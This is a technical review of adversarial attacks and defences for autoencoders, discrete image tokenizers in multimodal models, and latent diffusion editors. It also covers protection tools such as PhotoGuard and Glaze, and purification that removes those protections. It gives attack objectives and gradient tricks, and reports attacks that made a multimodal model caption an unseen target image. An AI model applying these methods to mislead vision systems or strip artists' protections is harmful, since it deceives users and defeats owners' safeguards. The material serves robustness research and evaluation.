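Kuzina and colleagues prove a bound on how far the corrected codes for an altered image can be from the encoder's codes for the original. They measure this distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound is the sum of three quantities: the distance between the sampler's current distribution and the true posterior, the error in the encoder's approximation for the original image, and the effect of the attack on the true posterior. More sampling reduces the first quantity, and the third shrinks faster than the square root of the size of the change to the image.

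The proof covers only very small changes, so it explains why the defence could work but doesn't guarantee protection at a realistic budget. The bound also gives no information once the KL divergence measuring the encoder's error reaches 2, because the error enters as $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ and total variation can't exceed 1. A code with 40 independent coordinates would reach that point with an average KL divergence of only 0.05 per coordinate.

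The experiments used untargeted attacks of 50 steps. The table compares an ordinary VAE with the same VAE after correction, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 for the attacked images. Similarity is measured between the reconstructions of the attacked and original images, and accuracy is that of a linear classifier applied to the codes.

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
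| Similarity under attack, no defence | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Similarity under attack, corrected | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Accuracy under attack, corrected | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, no defence | 90% | 78% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, corrected | 76% | 56% | 42% |

The correction greatly improved the reconstructions of digits but helped much less on clothing. It also reduced the pixel error on unaltered images, from 579 to 478 on MNIST. The results were poor for classifiers, whose accuracy under attack stayed below 20%. Their accuracy on unaltered images also fell on every dataset, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the method doesn't reduce performance on such images.

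The researchers trained the classifiers on the encoder's mean codes but tested them on corrected codes, which follow a different distribution, and this may explain part of the fall. Training the classifiers on corrected codes might help. The fall also depended on the task. A classifier that named the digit's colour kept its perfect accuracy on unaltered images, and its accuracy under attack rose from 6% to 62%.

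The main practical drawback is that the defence is slow. Kuzina and colleagues tried up to 1,000 sampling steps per image, and both robustness and running time increased with the number of steps. Each step requires several gradients through the decoder, so 500 steps of ten small moves each would need at least 5,000 gradients for a reconstruction that normally takes one pass through the decoder. Ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also needs continuous codes, so it can't correct the output of a discrete image tokenizer.

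In the main tests, the attacker didn't know about the correction, and GRILL later damaged a defended NVAE more than an ordinary adaptive attack did. The similarity scores above therefore probably overstate how well the correction would work against a white-box attack.

The table below compares the defences. For those built into training, the attacker's gradients came from the defended model itself.

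| Defence | Main cost | Main evidence | Strongest attack tried | Did the attack include the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-correlation penalty | Blurrier reconstructions, large batches | Targeted attacks do worse, but no consistent gain against untargeted ones | Long latent and output searches | Yes |
| Seatbelt-VAE | A larger, hierarchical model | 57% accuracy from attacked codes on SVHN, against 15% for a VAE | Latent attack on all layers at once | Yes |
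| Auxiliary information | Known properties for the training images | Better reconstructions of attacked galaxy images than a β-VAE | One gradient step | Yes |
| Smooth encoder | An attack during every training step, uncertain effect on reconstructions | 87% accuracy on coloured digits at budget 0.2, against 2% for a VAE | Attack on a classifier of codes | Yes |
| AVAE | Extra encoding during training, uncertain effect on reconstructions | 55% accuracy in the same test | Attack on a classifier of codes | Yes |
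| Training on altered codes | An attack during every training step | Better results against small changes to the code | Targeted attack on the code, none on the image | Yes |
| Monte Carlo correction | Hundreds of sampling steps per image, lower classifier accuracy | Similarity of 0.76 on attacked MNIST images, against 0.36 | GRILL | Not in the main tests, but yes with GRILL |

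## Testing image tokenizers in multimodal models

Some multimodal models process an image as a sequence of tokens, much as they process text. A discrete image tokenizer produces this sequence. Its encoder computes a vector for each position, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite, learned codebook. A decoder can rebuild the image from the chosen entries, so the tokenizer is an autoencoder whose code is a list of whole numbers. TiTok, for example, represents a 256 by 256 pixel image as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. At 13 bits per token, the image takes up 208 bytes.

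Continuous encoders such as CLIP pass every small change in an image on to the model that uses their output. Quantisation removes some of these changes, so several researchers have proposed it as a defence.

### How quantisation treats a small change

Write $h_i$ for the encoder's vector at position $i$ and $e_k$ for the codebook entries. The quantiser chooses

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k\rVert_2.$$

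The vectors that lie nearest to the same entry form a cell. Suppose that the vectors have one coordinate and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, so the boundary between the cells is at 0.5:

| Encoder output before attack | Encoder output after attack | Entry before | Entry after | Change passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Quantisation removes a change of 0.3 in the first row but turns a change of 0.1 into a change of 1 in the second. An attacker can search for the changes that quantisation enlarges.

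As with rounding, the gradient through the quantiser is zero almost everywhere, so attackers usually compute the gradient as if the quantiser returned its input unchanged. This is called the straight-through estimator. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.45, which the quantiser maps to the entry 0, and the attacker wants the entry 1. The squared error is $(0 - 1)^2$, and its gradient with respect to the entry is −2. The estimator passes this −2 to the encoder, so the search raises 0.45 towards the boundary.

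### Attacking the vectors before quantisation

An attack can also avoid the quantiser. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, maximise the distance that the encoder's vectors move before quantisation:

$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(x + d) - h_i(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of vectors. This is an untargeted latent attack. It needs no labels, no codebook and no access to the model that reads the tokens. They optimise it with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

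Changing as many tokens as possible is not necessarily a better goal, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the content changed. A token's index is only a label, and entry 17 may resemble entry 4,000 more than it resembles entry 18. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted the changed tokens for FuseLIP, a model that represents images and text together and uses TiTok to tokenize images. At a budget of 4/255, attacks that misled FuseLIP changed about 127 of the 128 tokens, and attacks that failed changed 125 or 126. The count was more informative at 2/255 on the smaller of two FuseLIP models, where successful attacks changed 125 tokens on average and failed ones changed 77.

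The attack was weaker when it measured the distance between the chosen entries instead of the vectors before quantisation. At 4/255, the smaller FuseLIP still classified 50.2% of images correctly under this version, compared with 37.8% under the default. The two distances have different gradients, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the straight-through estimator gives both versions the same gradient information and that only the value of the loss differs. When the encoder's output moves from 0.10 to 0.40 in the example above, the distance before quantisation is 0.3 and the search can keep increasing it, but the distance between the entries is still 0 and gives the search no direction.

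### What the attacks did to TiTok, UniTok and FlexTok

The tokenizer UniTok was trained on 1.28 billion image-text pairs, so it can also classify images from class names alone. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the whole classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that use labels, and the straight-through estimator. At a budget of 2/255, average accuracy on three datasets fell from 84.1% to 0.0%. The latent attack was almost as effective without labels, reducing average accuracy to 4.4%.

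The gap between the two kinds of attack was larger on other models. Without an attack, a language model that reads images through UniTok averaged 66.9% accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures. At 2/255, its accuracy fell to 39.2% under the latent attack and to 10.0% under attacks on the whole model. At 4/255, the smaller FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, was 37.8% under the latent attack and 0% under AutoAttack. The latent attack is useful as a first test because it takes little compute, but withstanding it is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

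A targeted version of the attack moves an image's vectors towards those of another image. In the examples Bhagwatkar and colleagues show, a change of 4/255 made the language model caption the target image instead of the visible one, although the attack used only the tokenizer.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also decoded the tokens into images after untargeted latent attacks of 2,500 steps. TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, FlexTok's subjects remained clearly recognisable, and UniTok apparently fell in between. Yet the attacks were about equally effective against classifiers built on the three tokenizers, so a classifier may fail on tokens that still decode to a recognisable image. The comparison of reconstructions is based on a few example pictures, and the researchers leave explaining the differences to future work.

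In further examples from UniTok, a targeted latent attack made the reconstruction visibly take on parts of the target image, and the classifier mislabelled the reconstruction too. After a targeted label attack, the classifier mislabelled the altered image. The reconstruction still looked like the source and received the correct label, so a tester who inspected only reconstructions would have missed the attack.

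### Fine-tuning the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a defence that applies the FARE method for CLIP to tokenizers. They train the encoder, without labels, to keep its pre-quantisation vectors for altered images close to those the original encoder produces for the unaltered images. The codebook, the decoder and any language model stay frozen. Quantisation helps because a new vector only has to fall in the same cell as the old one for the rest of the system to receive the same token.

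They trained for one pass through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image. The table shows UniTok's average accuracy on the three datasets, in percent.

| Training budget | Unaltered | Label attack, 2/255 | Label attack, 4/255 | Latent attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 78.9 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 79.0 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 72.8 |
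| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 67.3 |

The label attacks ran through the fine-tuned model itself, so the improvement from zero is good evidence that the defence works. However, the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim on their project page that the method "minimally degrades clean performance", which is fair for a training budget of 4/255, where accuracy falls by an average of 1.7 points. At 8/255 it falls by 6.3 points on average and by 9 points on ImageNet. Training at 16/255 gives worse results than training at 12/255, both on unaltered images and under both label attacks.

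The last column shows that testing this defence with the latent attack alone would be misleading. At 4/255, that attack did no damage to the model trained at 8/255, while the label attack with the same budget lowered its accuracy to 50.1%. The latent attack therefore misses harmful changes that exist within the budget. On most of the fine-tuned TiTok models, it didn't change a single token on average. Training reduced the model's response to this specific attack, so a convincing test has to use a different one.

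The new encoders also made larger systems more robust, even though the other parts were not retrained. With a TiTok encoder trained at 8/255, FuseLIP's average accuracy on two classification and two retrieval tasks rose from 0.6% to 38.3% under attack at 4/255, and fell from 77.3% to 72.2% on unaltered inputs. For the language model that reads UniTok's tokens, the corresponding encoder raised accuracy under attack from 6.4% to 39.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs from 66.9% to 59.1%.

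Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared adversarial training of the encoder alone, without labels, to adversarial training of a whole classifier, with labels. A training step took 1.17 seconds per image for the encoder and 2.56 for the whole classifier. Training with labels gave better results on the task it was for, with 79.4% accuracy under attack on Imagenette. But when they put the resulting tokenizer into FuseLIP, its accuracy on unaltered inputs was only 31.8% and 15.2% on the two retrieval tasks. Their table for this comparison seems to mix results from two sizes of FuseLIP and to swap two columns, but however one reads it, encoders trained without labels at 8/255 did better, scoring between 53% and 65% on these tasks.

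### Crossing a boundary and going further

If almost every token changes even in failed attacks, something else must determine the damage. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of changing a token from the effect of moving the vector further. Both of its latent attacks push each vector towards the nearest cell boundary. The bounded attack stops rewarding movement once the token has changed, while the unbounded attack continues to reward it.

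If the earlier codebook also had the entries 2 and 3, a bounded attack might move a vector from 0.45 to 0.55, which changes its entry from 0 to 1. An unbounded attack might move it to 2.9, which changes the entry from 0 to 3. Both attacks change one token, but the second selects a much more distant entry, which probably stands for something less similar. Movement within the new cell doesn't affect a model that reads only the chosen entries, so the extra distance matters because it takes the vector into cells further away.

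Loughzali and colleagues tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays and photographs of retinas and skin lesions. UniTok and MedITok share an architecture, but MedITok was trained on medical images. VQ-16 has a single learned codebook, and FSQ rounds each coordinate to fixed levels instead of learning a codebook. They tested two ways of using the tokens. On the reconstruction path, the decoder rebuilds the image and a classifier labels it. On the token path, a linear classifier takes the codebook entries directly as input.

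They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the attack has reversed nearly all the rankings. The table gives averages over the three datasets at a budget of 2/255.

| Tokenizer | Token path: unaltered | Bounded | Unbounded | Reconstruction path: unaltered | Unbounded | Label attack |
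|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.919 | 0.868 | 0.239 | 0.954 | 0.923 | 0.000 |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.721 | 0.946 | 0.921 | 0.000 |
| VQ-16 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.901 | 0.005 |
| FSQ | 0.855 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.000 |

On MedITok, the bounded and unbounded attacks each changed about 99% of the tokens, but the unbounded attack moved the vectors more than twice as far and did far more damage on the token path. It also did far more damage in LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that reads images through MedITok. At 8/255, LLaVA-Med correctly answered 98% of simple questions about the type of image or part of the body after the bounded attack, and 1% after the unbounded one. Random noise of the same size changed 75% of the tokens, but LLaVA-Med still answered 98% of the questions correctly. These tests used only 20 images per dataset, but the difference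 between the two attacks is too large to be due to chance.

Loughzali and colleagues suggest that ordinary compression or transmission errors might cause the same failures without an attacker. Their own result for random noise makes this unlikely, at least for errors that resemble noise.

They conclude that tokenizers fail in opposite ways on the two paths, because the label attack destroys the reconstruction path but does little damage to the token path, while the unbounded attack does the reverse. The evidence for such a clear reversal comes mainly from MedITok. On VQ-16, the label attack lowered the token path's score by 0.10, while the unbounded attack lowered it by 0.03. The label attack also targeted the classifier on the reconstruction path, so we would expect it to do less damage elsewhere. A label attack aimed at the token path might have broken that too, as AutoAttack did with UniTok.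 The classifiers that read the reconstructions were also easy to fool without any tokenizer, so the zeros in the last column don't show that the tokenizer is the weak part. The practical advice that a tester should attack the path the finished system uses still holds.

MedITok was the most accurate tokenizer on unaltered images but also the most vulnerable to the unbounded attack, so training on medical data did not make it robust. The extra vulnerability is hard to attribute to the medical data, because the two tokenizers may differ in other aspects of their training.

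These budgets may not match those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The main results use pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, where a change of 2/255 is one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, but notes in the appendix describe the budgets differently.

None of the six defences that Loughzali and colleagues tried protected both paths on any tokenizer. Adding random noise to the image raised MedITok's score on the token path from 0.104 to 0.828 under the unbounded attack at 8/255, but that attack did not take the noise into account. Fine-tuning the encoder, the decoder or both gave scores of 0.858 to 0.996 on the reconstruction path under ordinary attacks, but an adaptive attack reduced these scores to about zero on every tokenizer except FSQ.

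This failure doesn't refute the fine-tuning results of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who used all of ImageNet and computed new attacks at every step. Loughzali and colleagues trained on 128 images with attacks computed in advance. The two groups also tested different paths.

Another of the six defences takes a majority vote over several noisy quantisations and can certify that the answer stays the same under small changes. For FSQ, it certified at least 98% of images on two datasets, but accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

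### Does quantisation protect a model?

The argument for quantisation is that it leaves an attacker fewer outcomes to choose from. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) argues that quantising a model's input with a small codebook shrinks the set of inputs an attacker can produce, and that the benefit decreases as the codebook grows. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2023) quantises image patches for a similar purpose. *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (2019) reports 83% accuracy on MNIST under an adaptive attack, compared with 55% for an earlier defence that cleans images with a generative model.

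Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, report that discrete features bring CLIP's representations of clean and altered images closer together. Their method also includes adversarial training, so its overall success can't be attributed to quantisation alone.

One of the largest reported advantages of quantised codes comes from work on radio signals. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) trained a classifier to recognise six ways of encoding data in a radio wave. They attacked it using projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.1, then passed the altered signals through an autoencoder before classifying them. Accuracy stayed above 95% with a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a quantised code, but fell to 54% with an ordinary VAE.

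The attack appears not to have been adaptive. Its formulas use the gradient of the classifier's loss, and Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe no step in which the attack passes through the autoencoder. They call it a white-box attack, but it is white-box only with respect to the classifier. The experiment therefore shows that the VQ-VAE is better at filtering out a change computed without knowledge of the autoencoder, but not that either autoencoder would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

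They also built the quantiser into the classifier, which kept about 90% accuracy at the same budget, while the ordinary classifier fell to about 33%. An attack on the combined model has to get a gradient through the quantiser, and they don't explain how theirs did. If the gradient was mostly zero or very noisy, accuracy could have stayed at 90% because the attack failed to find inputs that fool the model.

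Neither result transfers easily to image tokenizers. Each signal consists of 2,048 normalised numbers, so a budget of 0.1 has no simple equivalent in pixel steps. The VQ-VAE compresses each signal about 146 times, into 64 tokens from a codebook of 128 entries. That may preserve enough detail to tell six classes of signal apart, but a tokenizer for photographs has to preserve much more.

Speech recognition provides a better test, because Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared ordinary and adaptive attacks on the same systems. They passed recordings through neural audio codecs, which compress sound with a series of codebooks. Each codebook quantises the error left by the one before, so more codebooks preserve more detail. An attack that ignored the codec raised the share of words that the recogniser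 Whisper got wrong from 5% to 38%. With the codec EnCodec in front of Whisper, the error rate under this attack was 11%. Codecs with a medium number of codebooks seemed to protect best.

Prescott and colleagues then used an attack that replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries:

$$\tilde{q} = \sum_k w_k e_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h - e_k\rVert_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert h - e_l\rVert_2^2/\tau)}.$$

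The average approaches the nearest entry as the temperature $\tau$ falls. In the codebook with entries 0 and 1, at $\tau = 0.1$, an encoder output of 0.45 gives an average of 0.27, and a small increase in the output raises the average by almost four times as much. At an output of 0.10, the average barely responds. The gradient therefore directs the search to vectors close to a boundary, where a small change can switch the token. The straight-through estimator uses a slope of 1 at both outputs.

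This attack largely removed the advantage of using a medium number of codebooks. The standard adaptive attack had made the codecs look more robust than they were. It treated the entire codec as an identity function, so it lacked the gradients of the encoder, quantiser and decoder. Part of the new attack's strength may come from restoring those gradients rather than from the weighted average. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for lowering $\tau$, so a tuned attack might do more damage.

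An attack using the straight-through estimator was enough to reduce UniTok's accuracy to zero, so quantisation alone doesn't protect that model. It might still help with a much smaller codebook, as the 2024 argument predicts. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, which allows about $8 \times 10^{28}$ combinations at each position.

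## Testing the autoencoder inside latent diffusion models

Many image generators use a VAE with continuous codes instead of discrete tokens. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, removes noise from the codes of a pretrained VAE, because working on full-size images takes a lot of computation. To edit a photograph according to a text prompt, it typically does the following:

1. The encoder $E$ converts the photograph $x$ into a code, $z_0 = E(x)$.
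2. The model mixes the code with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is closer to 0 for a stronger edit.
3. A denoising network, guided by the prompt, predicts the noise and removes a little of it at a time.
4. The decoder converts the final code into an image.

The denoising network receives only the code, so an error in the code affects every later step. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy code is $0.8z_0 + 0.6\epsilon$, and 80% of any error in $z_0$ reaches the denoising network. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.04, only 20% does, but the edit also preserves much less of the original photograph.

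### PhotoGuard's two attacks

PhotoGuard uses this weakness to protect photographs. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, a different group from the one that attacked ImageBind, alter a photograph before its owner posts it, so that later attempts to edit it produce unrealistic results. Their encoder attack solves

$$\min_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert E(x + d) - z_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2,$$

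where $d$ is the change to the photograph, $\epsilon$ is now the perturbation budget, and $z_{\text{target}}$ can be the code of a plain grey image. Their diffusion attack compares finished images instead:

$$\min_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(x + d) - x_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f$ is the whole editing process. These are the latent and output attacks on autoencoders, with the denoising steps added to the output attack.

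The encoder attack needs gradients through the encoder alone, while the diffusion attack needs them through every denoising step, which required more memory than a 40 GB GPU has. Salman and colleagues therefore computed gradients through only a few steps. GRILL attacked only the encoder of DiffAE because decoding required a lot of computation, and *MIRAGE* (2026) gives the same reason for the later focus on encoders.

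Both attacks ran for 200 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16/255. The table compares 60 edits of altered photographs with edits of the originals made with the same prompts and random seeds. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a higher value means they differ more. For SSIM and PSNR, lower values mean a larger difference.

| Change to the photograph | FID | SSIM | PSNR |
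|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 0.75 | 19.2 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.9 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.6 |

Even random noise changes the edits somewhat, so a tester should measure an attack against that baseline. The diffusion attack did more damage than the encoder attack and could also suppress the prompt. For example, one prompt described two men at a wedding. The edited image still showed them in wedding suits after the encoder attack, though with visible flaws, but not after the diffusion attack.

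The diffusion attack isn't always stronger than the encoder attack. On InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) reports success rates of 75% for the encoder attack and 69% for the diffusion attack with the original prompts. With new prompts, the rates were 51% and 55%. The encoder attack never uses a prompt, so its drop can't come from overfitting to one. The new prompts were probably harder to disrupt, which may also explain much of the diffusion attack's smaller drop.

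An implementation that follows PhotoGuard's update rule as printed would subtract the accumulated change from the already altered image at every step. With steps of 2/255 in a constant direction, the total change would be 2/255, 6/255, 12/255 and then 20/255, which exceeds the budget at the fourth step. Subtracting the accumulated change from the original image avoids this.

### Glaze and Mist

Glaze and Mist protect artists against a different use of these models, fine-tuning an image generator on an artist's pictures to imitate the artist's style. Glaze makes a copy of an artwork in another style, then alters the original so that its features match those of the copy. According to the survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), Glaze uses LPIPS to limit the visible change. Its developers released it as a free application in March 2023.

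*Mist* (2023) combines feature matching with an attack on the denoising network. It maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lVert E(y) - E(x + d)\rVert_2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the random noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, $y$ is a target image and $w$ sets the relative weight of the terms. The first term rewards errors in the predicted noise, and the second rewards a code close to the target's. An earlier method, AdvDM, uses only the first term.

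### Is the encoder the weak part?

An attack on the denoising network's error could still succeed mainly by misleading the encoder, because the attack's gradient passes through both. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) investigated this with 600 pictures, including portraits, landscapes, artworks and anime. They gave every method a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps.

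They first compared the largest change in the code with the largest change in the pixels, after normalising both. The change in the code could be about ten times as large, even for AdvDM, which has no target code. This ratio would be more informative if compared with the ratio for random noise. The edited images also had much the same flaws as images that the VAE simply encoded and decoded, without the denoising network, which is good evidence that the encoder causes much of the damage.

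Their cost comparison gives further evidence. The full gradient of AdvDM's objective includes a factor for how the predicted noise responds to the code. Xue and colleagues left this factor out, which amounts to the approximation

$$\nabla_x L \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lambda(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right],$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is a weight for each noise level. The attack still runs the denoising network, but no longer needs gradients through it. The table gives results at the mildest of three editing strengths, where a higher FID means more disruption.

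| Protection | Objective | Memory | Time | FID after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 62 |
| AdvDM | Denoising error | 16 GB | 65 s | 252 |
| AdvDM with the approximation | Denoising error | 8 GB | 30 s | 243 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Target code | 8 GB | 30 s | 342 |
| Mist | Both | 16 GB | 65 s | 347 |

Leaving out the denoising network's derivative halved the computation and hardly weakened the attack. Mist and PhotoGuard used the same target image here, so comparing them shows that adding the denoising error to the encoder attack doubled the computation for almost no gain. A different weight $w$ might have helped more, but the encoder attack is the better first test of a latent diffusion model.

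However, the choice of measure can change the ranking of the attacks. A version of AdvDM with its objective reversed, so that the attack reduces the denoising error, blurred the edited pictures. With the approximation, this version had an FID of only 206, but the 53 respondents to a survey ranked its protection above PhotoGuard's and Mist's.

Xue and colleagues also conclude that the denoising network itself is robust, but their experiments show only that it is hard to attack using its gradients, which they describe as weak and unstable. When they attacked the code directly, with a budget about ten times the one for pixels, the network still predicted the noise reasonably well. In a further test, raising the budget from 16 to 256 didn't make the attack work. Athalye and colleagues list a failure to improve with a much larger budget as one of the signs that an attack's search is failing.

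Later results are consistent with theirs but have a similar limitation. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) found that diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and so have no encoder, are much harder to attack with projected gradient descent. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that attacks weakened sharply when they couldn't use the encoder's gradients. It calls the denoising network "extremely robust", based on small-scale experiments. Research on attacking the whole process continues, and *SPIN* (2026) reduces the computation required by estimating the finished code from a single intermediate denoising state.

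### Whether the protection lasts

A protective perturbation has to work on a system that its creator doesn't control. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that PhotoGuard might not work on future models, or if someone crops, filters or rotates the photograph. They proposed that the companies developing these models help keep the protection effective. *Glaze* (2023) also describes future-proofing as an inherent challenge.

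Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and a third tool, Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, with and without first processing the pictures to remove the protection, and then generated images for ten prompts. Five people compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on unprotected pictures, judging quality and style. They would prefer the image based on protected art about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and close to 0% of the time if it was very successful.

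With the most effective processing method, the median success rate across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The protections kept a little of their effect on average, but not enough to rely on. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). Choosing the best of four methods for each image gave higher rates, but that comparison favours the imitator because it allows four attempts against one.

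Glaze also did worse than expected even when no one tried to remove it. People preferred 30% of the images based on Glaze-protected art, whereas the tool's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning setup. This is a serious problem because artists can't choose the software an imitator uses.

Online workers made these comparisons because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences in style that other people miss, but Hönig and colleagues reply that buyers of art may not be experts either.

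Glaze's developers had already answered an earlier removal study in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023). According to Hönig and colleagues, the developers objected that the study relied on automatic measures and that its method worked poorly on contemporary artists. The 2024 experiments address both objections. The developers then released Glaze 2.1, which they claimed was more resistant to attacks of this kind, according to *GLEAN* (2024). An update can protect new pictures but not copies that people have already downloaded.

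More recent studies of photo editing also found that the protections often fail. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested several methods on photographs and artworks, and in most cases the edited image still followed the prompt closely. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six protections, including PhotoGuard and Mist, on 2,100 editing tasks. Processing the protected images before editing raised PSNR by 3–6 decibels, a 50–75% reduction in mean squared error, and lowered FID by 50–70%. Once the processing removes a perturbation, the image is unprotected against any later edit.

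### Resizing and changing the encoder

Resizing an image can remove its protection even when nobody intends to. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, point out that people often share photographs of 10 megapixels or more, which current editors first shrink to between 0.25 and about 4 megapixels. For a 12-megapixel photograph, this divides the height and width by a factor between 1.7 and 7.1, and the owner doesn't know the exact factor in advance.

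Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens a perturbation that resembles random noise. If the perturbation raises or lowers each pixel by 4 steps, averaging blocks of three by three pixels leaves a typical change of $4/\sqrt{9} \approx 1.3$ steps. In general, shrinking by a factor of $s$ divides the typical change by $s$. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of such a perturbation on edits of 2-megapixel photographs. The LPIPS difference from an ordinary edit was 0.157 at full size, 0.077 at half size and 0.044 at a third. The last two values are close to 0.079 and 0.052, the full-size difference divided by 2 and by 3.

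Their own method looks for a perturbation that works at every likely scale:

$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{s} \; \frac{\lVert E(R_s(x+d)) - E(R_s(x))\rVert_2}{\lVert E(R_s(x))\rVert_2},$$

where $R_s$ shrinks the image by a factor of $s$. The search concentrates on the scales where the protection is currently weakest. On two versions of the editor FLUX.2, its worst result across scales was 2.3 to 2.4 times as disruptive as that of the strongest published protection.

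Most of this gain may come simply from covering many scales. In one illustrated example, the smallest relative change in the code across scales was 0.44 when the search used a single resolution, 1.37 when it averaged over scales, and 1.54 with the full method. The method assumes access to the editor's encoder, so it addresses unknown resizing but not an unknown encoder.

Compression creates a similar difficulty. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that a larger perturbation budget can help a perturbation survive JPEG compression but makes the image visibly noisy. Xue and colleagues had reported that compression and cropping didn't fully remove protections, but they supported this with example pictures.

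Attacks often transfer between closely related models. Xue and colleagues computed attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that also worked on versions 1.5 and 2.1, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence of transfer between models that share an autoencoder. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports weaker results on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) therefore distinguishes tests on a different model from tests that change only the prompt, mask or random seed.

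To find out whether an encoder is vulnerable, a developer should attack it directly, using images at the resolution it will receive. One successful attack is enough to show a weakness, even if compressing the image would undo the attack. Someone who wants to protect a photograph needs the perturbation to keep working after resizing, compression and a change of encoder, so success on one known encoder isn't enough. An encoder may still be vulnerable even if a perturbation fails after such changes.

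### Training the encoder to resist

The same distinction applies to encoders trained to resist perturbation. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* presents SRL-VAE, a version of Stable Diffusion's VAE with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. At each training step, a search changes the image to make its reconstruction as bad as possible. The encoder then learns to produce a code that the decoder can turn back into the original image. A further penalty keeps the codes close to those of the old encoder so that, as with the fine-tuned tokenizers, the decoder and the denoising network need no retraining.

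The table gives the FID between edits of original and protected images, for 100 photographs. Lower values mean that the protection had less effect.

| Encoder | PhotoGuard | Mist | Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 221.1 | 146.1 | 86.4 |
| SRL-VAE | 68.4 | 60.5 | 57.3 |

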